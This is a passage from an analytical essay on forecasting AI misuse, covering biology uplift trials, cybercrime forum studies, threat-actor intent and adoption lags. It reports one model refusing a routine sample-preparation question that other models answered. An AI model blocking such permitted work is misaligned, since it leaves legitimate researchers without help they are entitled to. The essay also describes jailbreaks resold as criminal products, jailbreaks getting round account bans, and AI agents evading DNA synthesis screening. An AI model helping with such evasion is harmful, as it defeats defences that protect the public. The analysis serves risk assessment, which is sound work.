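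Misuse can increase sharply when a new model lowers the cost of an attempt below its expected return. Imagine a fraud that succeeds 2% of the time and brings in $1,000 when it does, so an attempt is worth $20 on average. If an attempt costs $25 in labour, the fraudster loses money. If a model cuts the cost to $15, every additional target is worth trying, even though the success rate hasn't changed. A projection from the old record would have the right success rate per attempt but far too few attempts.

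Something like this seems to have happened in cybercrime. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

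### How test results expire

These problems are clearest in biology, because there is so little real misuse to study. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, found only 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks that one database records for the past 50 years. Judgements about AI and biological weapons therefore rely heavily on experiments with volunteers, and the results of these experiments go out of date much as records of misuse do.

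In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play attackers and write an attack plan. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three, working on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four biologists and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility.

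Plans made with a model scored 3.30 on average and those made without one 3.52. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64), and no plan was rated satisfactory. The results of three further teams suggested that the people mattered more than the model. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15. The third had expertise in getting round safeguards and came first, mostly by reading scientific papers carefully.

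The models in RAND's study dated from summer 2023. By the time the report was published in January 2024, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and Google had released Gemini, so the result already applied to an earlier set of models.

The result rules out a dramatic improvement in planning for teams like these, but not a modest one. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, on a scale where a plan needed a 7 to count as satisfactory. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Nobody attempted any laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues also state that they did not measure how far the models were from being useful, which a reader would need to know to judge when the result would stop holding.

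OpenAI's 100-participant study of GPT-4 similarly found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit over the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Within weeks of the two reports, Walsh (2024) warned against treating them as conclusive.

Two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found very different results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had no model on three of the four tests with a suitable comparison.

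The allocation was only partly random. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 mostly did one task under one condition, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so users could gain more from the same models by learning to use them well. The study used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025. By the time the study was published in February 2026, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5.

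**Novices in a laboratory.** The same generation of models made much less difference when people had to do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted harmless versions of tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, working in a fully equipped laboratory without instructions.

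Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Of the people with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people with models than without reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

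The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for the average novice using those models for eight weeks, but weak evidence against a moderate one, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also provides little evidence about people who are better at using models, and none about trained biologists. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even those who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

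Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each task. But the tasks were not independent. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so only the rates for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production should be multiplied. With models, 16% succeeded at cloning and 18% at virus production, which would give a completion rate of about 3% if the two were unrelated. Without models, the rates were 18% and 12%, which would give about 2%. In both groups a larger share finished, probably because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the other. The counts are tiny, but they fit the earlier point that successes cluster.

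Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, wrote for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks. Participants got GPT-5 with about two weeks to go and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper appeared six months after the last session, so it too described models that the leading companies had since replaced.

### Which step held the novices back

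One common interpretation of Active Site's result was that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by practice and that a chatbot can't put into words. If so, the result should hold for a long time, because better answers wouldn't improve anyone's manual skill. The participants gave this view some support by rating YouTube more helpful than any single model.

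Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged that reading in November. They re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right components on a computer before assembling anything. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and used them. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination of components and a method that could have worked. The 12 who finished were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

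The models had often given bad advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the cloning task instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, fixing this one computer step might have doubled the number of people who succeeded in the laboratory, without any improvement in manual skill.

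In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further than the reanalysis supports when they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. More than half of those with a workable approach still failed, and virus production remained hard for both groups. But the reanalysis does undermine the idea that the null result reflected a fixed human limit.

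Machines may take over even the manual steps. In *LabApprentice* (2026), published the same month, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while researchers designed the experiments and did the bench work. If novices could hand more of the physical work to machines, a trial of how well they follow written advice would no longer be the relevant test.

The newest trial is also the least conclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a pre-launch version of the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. Unlike the models in earlier trials, Beam was about as new as the report on it. But the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work. It also used a different baseline,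 another model rather than the internet. Equal scores would suggest that releasing Beam adds little to what people can already get. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to release Beam, but both models could still be much more helpful than the internet.

METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so rigorous trials are hard to run quickly. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows more risk than the quicker tests did, so it doesn't suit open-weight models.

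Null results go out of date faster than positive ones because they put no upper limit on the benefit from more capable models. A benefit measured in 2025 is still a lower limit for those models if safeguards and defences stay the same. Even a large positive result would not translate directly into attacks, because most people who could do more harm don't want to. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

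Scientists are a concern as well as novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases of concerning biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September, all involving scientists using Claude. The laboratory trials of novices do not cover such cases.

### When defences improve too

A more capable model can be misused less. In the earlier example, hosted system A's safeguards let through 10% of its 200 would-be misusers, and its help was enough for half of those, giving 10 cases. If its successor's help is enough for everyone who gets through, but its safeguards let through only 2% of the same 200 people, there will be four cases, even though the model is twice as useful to anyone who gets past the safeguards.

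Developers do tighten safeguards in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added them to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Stricter safeguards can also block ordinary users. A researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), describes asking six models a routine question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, but its less capable predecessor and four open-weight models answered. An expert gave the best two answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, higher marks than the older Claude's. People blocked by stricter safeguards therefore have good alternatives, which makes displacement more likely.

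Results from safeguard tests also go out of date, sometimes without a new model. *BioTIER* (2026) measured how 52 models responded to biology questions of varying risk. When the researchers repeated the test on four leading models in July, the responses of three had changed markedly since May. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) now tracks such changes regularly. Most models were stable from early October to early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

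Defenders can also lower attackers' chance of success by making a single step much harder. Suppose attackers' reliability rises from 95% to 99% on nine of the ten steps, while a new defence cuts it to 30% on the tenth. Their chance of completing all ten falls from 60% to 27%. Ordering synthetic DNA could be such a step, because suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. AI tools can redesign proteins to make their sequences harder for screening software to recognise. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs that their makers had patched against this. Two reliably caught even very short fragments of redesigned sequences, exceeding the standard in the US screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have also outperformed the median expert on a test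 of evading such screening, so the programs will need further updates.

### Who gains first

In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A plausible reason for the difference is that an attacker can use an unreliable tool on a hundred targets and be content with five successes, whereas a company that lets an unreliable tool change its live systems may cause the outage it wanted to prevent.

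Defenders may have an advantage if they get access to new models first, and Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to try to give them that head start. Once they fix a flaw, no later model can exploit it, so their gains can accumulate in a way that successful break-ins do not. The NCSC also found that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that current attack software is easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

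These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the next few months and the other concerns what well-run organisations can eventually achieve. The rise since September supports Chismon's view for now, but it is much weaker evidence about organisations that fix flaws promptly. A single national attack rate would not distinguish those organisations from the ones that leave old flaws open.

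## When threat actors change what they want and what they can do

Misuse could change a great deal even if nobody released another model, because the people behind it learn new skills, change their minds and make way for others. Defence analysts often describe this human side of a threat with a formula that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

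*Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) shows that intelligence agencies in Britain and the United States already assessed threats this way before Singer wrote the formula down. The formula multiplies capability by intent, so a threat vanishes if either is zero. Singer was writing about disarmament, which reduces capability, but Greenhough points out in *The origin of threat assessment* that the Cold War threat ended through a loss of intent, when the Soviet Union fell.

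In the four-factor formula used earlier, intention mostly affects *N*, the number of would-be misusers. Capability mostly affects *h*, the share of users for whom a model's help is enough, because a skilled person needs less help.

### Why the record fixes neither term

Suppose the record contains two successful instances of some misuse. Perhaps four people tried and half succeeded, or perhaps 50 tried and 4% succeeded. If a new model made every attempt succeed, the same number of attempts would produce four successes in the first scenario and 50 in the second. A full count of failed attempts would show which scenario was true for that period, but failures are easy to miss, and the count wouldn't show how many people will try next year.

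Researchers still disagree about why al-Qaeda has never carried out a successful chemical, biological or nuclear attack on the United States. Leitenberg (2019), in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, blames incompetence for the failure of the group's biological weapons programme in Afghanistan, and found no sign that the group resumed it after allied troops overran its facilities in December 2001. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that the group had the ambition throughout and some of the technical ability, but that American and allied intelligence services stopped it.

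Neither account is easy to check. Harmouch relies heavily on al-Qaeda's own publications, which the group also uses to frighten enemies and attract recruits. He also relies heavily on a former acting head of the CIA, who gives the agency much of the credit. Leitenberg relies on a lack of public evidence, but a secret programme might not leave any. The disagreement matters for projection. If incompetence held al-Qaeda back, a tool that supplied expertise would be the main worry. But if outside pressure held it back, the group could become more dangerous without any new tool as soon as that pressure eased.

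### Four changes with different effects

When existing threat actors gain skill, the old record is still fairly useful. The same people are doing the same thing with more success, so an analyst may be able to spot a trend and extend it. But trends in skill can reverse. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how the jihadist group Islamic State made its vehicle bombs deadlier through years of trial and error in the mid-2010s. Their quality fell towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, as the group lost its engineers and their practical knowledge.

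When existing actors choose new aims, there may be no trend to extend. Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, at first mainly to make propaganda images. Broekaert and Clarke later found some of them discussing how chatbots might help with attacks, although they saw more talk than demonstrated results. Even with a perfect count of the propaganda images, an analyst could not have predicted how many supporters would start asking about attacks. The count would still have shown who was using the tools and for what cause.

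New actors are harder to anticipate because the record contains nothing about them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that different features of a tool attract different people. Lower costs appeal to people seeking money, while the ability to reach many targets at once also appeals to governments and ideological groups. Ease of use attracts opportunists with little experience. If a tool has so far been cheap but hard to use, its record will mostly cover professional criminals and will be a poor guide to what happens once the tool becomes easy to use.

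In an invented example, 100 experienced fraudsters each try one fraud a year and 40% succeed, which makes 40 successful frauds. The next year their success rate rises to 50%, and 900 beginners join them, of whom 10% succeed, bringing the total to 140. An analyst who had foreseen the improvement in skill, but not the beginners, would have predicted 50. The average success rate has dropped from 40% to 14%, so someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that fraudsters were becoming less skilled.

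New actors are also a problem for Singer's formula, because analysts can estimate capability and intention only for an actor they have identified. Vandepeer argues that the formula suited clearly defined states and is too simple for threats from loosely organised groups and individuals. Analysts sometimes add a third term for opportunity, but they still have to identify the actor to estimate it.

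Threat actors may also change their behaviour in response to safeguards or publicity. Unlike the other changes, this one comes from the people trying to prevent misuse, who sometimes cause it by acting on the record of observed misuse.

### How opportunity shapes intention

Singer's formula treats capability and intention as separate terms, but a change in what people can do may also change what they want to do. The argument runs as follows:

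1. People seldom set out to do something that they believe is beyond them or not worth the cost.
2. What they believe they can do depends on the tools they know about and on what others say about those tools.
3. A new model, or news of one, can change those beliefs without changing anyone's underlying goals.
4. So a new model, or news of one, can change how many people intend a particular misuse.

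Part of the support comes from criminology. In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, in which a typical crime requires a motivated offender to meet a suitable target where no capable guardian is present. They used it to explain why burglary in the United States had risen in the 1960s even as many of the social conditions blamed for crime improved. More homes stood empty during the day as more women took jobs, and valuable goods such as televisions became easier to carry away.

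The theory takes the supply of motivated offenders as given, so it explains how crime can rise without a change in motivation. It doesn't establish that opportunity creates intention, so the argument needs its first premise. With that premise, the two terms reinforce each other. If a better tool doubles the chance of success, and twice as many people try because the odds are better, the number of successful cases rises fourfold. Anyone who projected from the tool's effect on success alone would expect the number only to double.

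The theory also suggests why two equally capable models may present different opportunities for misuse. A provider that monitors its users acts as a guardian, but an open-weight model running on someone's own computer has no such guardian.

A 1999 message between two al-Qaeda leaders is unusually direct evidence for the second premise, that people's beliefs about what they can do depend partly on what others say. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent the message to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief, on 15 April. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons, and he wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the message came from two computers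 that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller claimed that they had been stolen from Atef's office.

Al-Zawahiri may have had in mind a warning by William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

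Leitenberg concludes that overheated public discussion in the United States provoked the programme. The message is better evidence for this than a public statement would be, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had little reason to pose. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, said al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda also had wider ambitions before the message. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. The warnings therefore probably did more to steer an existing ambition towards biological weapons than to create a new one.

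The case also shows that threat actors' intentions depend on what they believe they can do, and that those beliefs may be wrong. Al-Zawahiri seems to have believed the warnings that production was easy, and the programme failed. Exaggerated claims about what an AI model can do could similarly lead people to attempt things that the model can't help them with. Most would fail, but some might find other help.

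### Why many groups keep familiar methods

The Modern War Institute's *What the Hezbollah Pager Attack Reminds Us About the Logic and Risks* notes that firearms, basic explosives and blades are still the main weapons of terrorism worldwide. If opportunity shaped intention so strongly, we might expect terrorists to have moved on from these by now. But these weapons are cheap and need little training, and preparing to use them gives the police less to notice. New ideas are also risky, and the article cites estimates that 80 to 90% of creative ideas fail.

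In *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, Dolnik (2006) asked why a group that wanted to kill many people would spend scarce resources on an unfamiliar technology when it could attack more often with weapons that worked. Dolnik traced the history of terrorist methods, then tested ten possible causes of innovation against four groups, including Aum Shinrikyo and the Greek organisation November 17.

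Dolnik found that most advances had been incremental, as terrorists got better at using what they already had. Groups under pressure from security forces or rivals typically adjusted their methods, chose a wider range of targets or attacked more intensely. The best predictor of radical innovation, however, was a fascination with a particular weapon or technology, or with innovation itself.

Four groups are too few to separate ten possible causes, and a group's fascination is easier to recognise after the group has acted on it. Experts at a 2010 workshop sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed that innovation was a constant feature of terrorism but said that little was known about what drives it or how to predict it. More recent work on drones includes both what a group wants and what it can get. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) sets out a model in which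 factors inside a group, such as its goals and leadership, combine with outside help and access to equipment. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), innovation occurs "when intent and capacity align".

So the objection is right about what most groups do, but it is a weaker reason to expect little change from AI, because someone can use a chatbot to translate propaganda or plan a journey without giving up a familiar weapon. Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State had so far used AI in this way, to remove small obstacles. They saw little evidence that it had brought the group more recruits or a larger audience, though they expect small gains in efficiency to add up.

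How reassuring terrorists' conservatism is also depends on the type of misuse. Thousands of people commit fraud, so the amount of fraud depends largely on what most of them do. A biological attack would need only one unusual group, and Dolnik's results suggest that such a group might choose a biological weapon out of fascination with it, even if a simpler weapon would serve its aims better.

### Assuming that adversaries think alike

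Analysts estimating an adversary's intentions often assume that the adversary thinks as they do, an error known as mirror-imaging. Goldstein and Sastry call it mirroring and mention it as one reason why researchers' expectations of misuse differ from what happens.

Their encryption case fits this description, though they don't specifically attribute it to mirroring. Officials feared Soviet break-ins, but criminals used the code to hide crimes such as the sexual abuse of children. The officials worked for one superpower and were watching another, so they naturally thought of the Soviets first. Better intelligence about Soviet computing skills would not have corrected the mistake.

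AI researchers can make a similar mistake when they judge an attack by their own standards. Several teams have tested how well language models write convincing phishing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda contrast this with Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that some scammers write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. These scammers don't want more convincing emails, so the tests measure the wrong thing for them.

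Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too subtly for a person to notice but enough to make a computer misidentify them. A 2013 paper helped start this field, and more than 7,700 of the works citing it discuss such attacks on image classifiers. As of January 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of criminals using the mathematically optimised version of the technique to cause harm in a working system; people who wanted to fool a camera instead did things like wear a mask.

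The error is harder to avoid when there is almost no record to check against. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using probabilities that dozens of biological weapons experts had estimated. Leitenberg objects that these figures were probably based on little or no intelligence about terrorists' plans. The exercise therefore assessed how vulnerable the country was to an attack, but not whether anyone was likely to attempt one. Experts in biological weapons can say what a capable attacker could do, but they aren't necessarily good judges of what a terrorist would choose.

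Analysts can correct some of these mistakes by studying what threat actors say among themselves. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed them to use tools that unbelievers had trained. In later videos they blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on imitating living beings. An analyst thinking only about cost and video quality would not have predicted the argument or the blurring. Broekaert and Clarke consider such conversations especially valuable because supporters tend to try new technologies before the organisation endorses them.

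### When policy changes the pattern

Even an accurate account of what threat actors want and do can stop being accurate once someone acts on it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general point, now called the Lucas critique, that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but this pattern depended partly on what workers and firms expected prices to do. If a government accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it and take it into account when setting wages and prices, and the benefit would disappear.

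The same objection applies to bans on AI accounts. If 80 of every 100 abusive accounts share a pattern in their prompts, a provider that bans every account with that pattern might expect misuse to fall by 80%. But if half of the banned users return with reworded prompts, misuse falls by only 40%, and the pattern no longer identifies any abusive accounts. Other banned users may move to another model.

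Threat reports could have a similar effect when they describe how a company caught someone, since attackers can read them. There is some evidence that extremists pay attention to monitoring. In August 2023 a media outlet that supports Islamic State published advice on using ChatGPT safely. By April 2026 a user of the group's chat server was recommending models that run on one's own computer, because they would not send questions to "companies that may report you to the feds". These examples don't isolate the effect of published reports, since anyone might guess that a company monitors its service, or show how many people change their behaviour. In April 2025, 20 months after the advice appeared, Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser who had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives.

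Publicity can also encourage misuse, as al-Zawahiri's message suggests. Reporting that a model made some crime easy may give other people the idea. But if companies keep quiet, defenders won't learn what to look for. A company can reduce this conflict by describing what potential victims should watch for while withholding details of its own detection methods.

In 2008 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Homeland Security assessment and recommended that risk models include an adversary who adapts. Leitenberg objected that an "intelligent" and "adaptive" enemy would need abilities that no terrorist group had. This is a fair criticism of any model that assumes expert biologists, but people can adapt without much technical skill. In February 2024 Hezbollah's leader reportedly told members to stop using mobile phones, which Israel could track, and to use older technology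 such as pagers instead. This adaptation made the group vulnerable in another way. That September thousands of its pagers exploded in an attack that Israel probably carried out.

When a policy changes, patterns that reflect attackers' needs tend to last longer than patterns that reflect their habits. Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and constraints, which the policy does not change, and using them to work out how people would behave under the new rules. A fraudster can reword a prompt in seconds but still has to receive the money, so a pattern in payments should last longer than one in wording.

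The critique applies to removing a safeguard as well as to adding one. Harmouch argues that sustained pressure on al-Qaeda explains why it never carried out the attacks it wanted, and that governments have since relaxed that pressure. If so, the years without those attacks are poor evidence of what the group will do now. An AI company would make the same mistake if it removed a filter because hardly anyone tried to get past it, when the filter was what deterred them.

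## Adoption lags

Even a threat actor who wants to use a new AI capability, and would use it well, may take months or years to adopt it. Published dates rarely mark when this adoption lag began or ended, so estimates based on them are often wrong.

### From demonstration to published case

In the following invented case, the months count from when researchers first demonstrate a capability.

| Stage | Month |
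|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrate the capability | 0 |
| A model that has it reaches threat actors | 4 |
| Threat actors hear what it can do | 5 |
| One of them tries it | 7 |
| That person builds it into a working method | 10 |
| Others begin to copy the method | 12 |
| An investigator detects a case | 15 |
| Someone publishes the case | 18 |

The adoption lag was six months, from month 4, when threat actors gained access, to month 10, when they first used the capability. Measuring from the demonstration to the first published case gives 18 months, because it also includes the four months before threat actors had access and the eight months between first use and publication.

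The first published case of a misuse appears after every stage of adoption except the spread to other people, which may not have begun. The publication date therefore falls after the first misuse and often before the misuse becomes widespread.

Detection can add a particularly long delay when misuse is rare. If investigators detect 5% of cases, the first one they detect will be, on average, about the 20th to occur. Reaching 20 cases takes 20 months at one case a month, but one month at 20 cases a month. Misuse may therefore already be fairly common when the first case is recorded.

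Other errors make the lag look too short. A victim may blame AI for something a person did, or a company may publish an experiment that never became a working method. In the invented case, a report of the attempt in month 7 would describe real misuse, but not yet a method anyone could rely on.

### When it pays to switch

A simple rule is that threat actors switch to a new method when the expected gain exceeds the cost of learning it, the added risk of exposure and the loss of a method that already works. For someone who is after money, this becomes:

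(*g* − *e*) × *T* > *L* + *M*

Here *g* is the extra income per week, *e* is the expected weekly cost of the added exposure, and *T* is the number of weeks the new method will keep working. *L* is the cost of learning it, and *M* is the income lost while the old method is not in use.

Suppose a fraudster earns $2,000 a week and an AI tool would raise that to $2,300. Using a monitored model adds a 1% chance each week of losing $20,000, so *e* is $200 and the net gain is $100 a week. Accounts and tutorials cost $400, and working half-time for two weeks while learning the tool loses another $2,000 in earnings. The switch pays only if the new method lasts more than 24 weeks, so a fraudster who expects the provider to block it after ten weeks will keep using the old method.

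The time the switch takes to pay for itself can change without any change in the model's capability. If the fraudster could run an equally good model privately, *e* would fall to zero and the switch would pay for itself after eight weeks. If someone sold a ready-made $400 tool that needed no practice, the switch would pay for itself after four weeks, even with the monitoring.

The old method may also fail. If the police shut it down, the fraudster no longer gives up $2,000 a week by switching, so the weekly gain from the new method rises from $300 to $2,300. We should expect some people to ignore a tool for years and then adopt it within weeks, for reasons unrelated to AI.

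The rule may also explain why few attackers seemed to be using AI to write phishing emails when Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked in January 2025. AI made the emails cheaper and easier to write, and perhaps better at evading defences. But *g* would still be small if, as they suggest, writing was not what limited phishing.

Few criminals calculate this explicitly, and some people try new tools because they enjoy them. The rule is more useful for predicting what would change a threat actor's mind than for predicting when they will adopt a tool.

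### How use spreads

Researchers often find that the adoption of an innovation follows an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt first, then many copy them, and growth slows as fewer likely users remain. The curve is usually modelled as a logistic function, in which the odds of having adopted (adopters divided by non-adopters) grow by a constant factor in each period.

Suppose 1% of the fraudsters who might use a tool have adopted it, and the odds double every three months. The share using it will be 4% after six months, 14% after a year and 72% after two years. Someone who extended a straight line from the first six months would predict 13% after two years.

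The switching rule can produce this shape even if people don't copy each other. If the tool improves steadily and most people need a similar gain before they will switch, few people will adopt it at first, and then many will within a short period.

Slow early growth does not mean a steep rise is coming. The first six months could look the same for a tool that only 10% of fraudsters ever find useful, or one that they try and abandon. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied more than 160 conversations from cybercrime forums as evidence of an early stage of diffusion. They found widespread scepticism, which a simple linear account of diffusion does not explain well.

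Packaged tools can speed up adoption without any new model. Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, which took some programming skill. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, a desktop program that used nearly the same technique but let people without programming skill make such videos.

Packaging has worked less well for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that WormGPT (26%), FraudGPT (18%) and DarkGPT (16%) accounted for 60% of the product mentions in the conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied. Many of the products on offer resold access to mainstream models with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Buyers complained about quality and worried that sellers were logging what they typed. A package that doesn't improve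 the result and adds a risk of exposure fails the switching rule, however easy it is to use.

### Nearly 98,000 forum threads

A team at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde conducted the largest study of how criminals talk about AI. They searched CrimeBB, a collection of posts from underground forums, for terms such as "ChatGPT", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from a plain-language description). The search returned 97,895 threads started between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

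That number is easy to misread because a thread qualified if a single post contained a search term, and the terms included words as common as "model". The team used a language model to sort the threads, and it put 97.3% of them in the category "other" and only 2,603 in categories about vibe coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of those 2,603 threads were irrelevant.

The team also used software to group the threads by topic and drew random samples to read. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples mattered because the threads the language model selected made AI coding seem much more prominent than it was.

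The team described two scenarios in advance, to mark the upper and lower ends of what might happen:

- In the **Stand-Alone Complex**, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, so that one person can run what used to take a gang. The economics and organisation of cybercrime change with it.
- In **Vibercrime**, people pick up coding assistants piecemeal. Skilled criminals save some time and more beginners join in, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

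The team's findings by the end of 2025 were closer to the second, and in some ways fell short of it. People with coding skills saved time on ordinary programming. Beginners got little from AI that they couldn't already get from ready-made scripts. The team found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of a criminal business. The main uses were spam websites, low-quality e-books, romance scams and similar schemes that earn little per attempt.

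The spam websites fit the switching rule well. From 2024 their owners complained that income was falling, partly because people were asking chatbots instead of using search engines. With their old method failing, the owners had less to lose by switching, and they responded by using language models to produce more pages.

Safeguards also seem to have slowed adoption. They can prevent people from building a business on jailbreaks even if somebody always finds a new one. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. In the rule's terms, *T* was too short to justify the effort. Users turned to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working, but found them slower and much less useful.

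The team later extended the data past the original cut-off to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had adopted Claude for coding on a large scale from January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Projecting the 2025 findings forward by even two months would have given the wrong number of people using the tools.

They would have been more accurate about who benefited. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from the tools without expertise, and people announced finished projects but then failed to make money from them. Discussion of agents increased, but it was mostly about dull administrative work. The team concluded that up to mid-2026 there was no evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime, and advised industry and the police not to panic.

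That conclusion covers only forums that anyone can join, and the team acknowledges that it excludes invitation-only groups and state hackers. They argue that if someone had found a valuable technique, related tools or guides would have gone on sale on the open forums. This argument is reasonable for specialised tools but weaker for general-purpose models, because people won't build a market for something they can already get with a subscription. For example, when forum users asked for bots that could browse like a human, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents.

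### Eighteen and 27 months on Dread

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied how AI spread through different parts of the fraud business. They analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network. They chose these communities by starting from Dread's main fraud community and following references to others. They left out marketplaces' official channels, where customers discuss purchases, because they wanted to study the exchange of knowledge.

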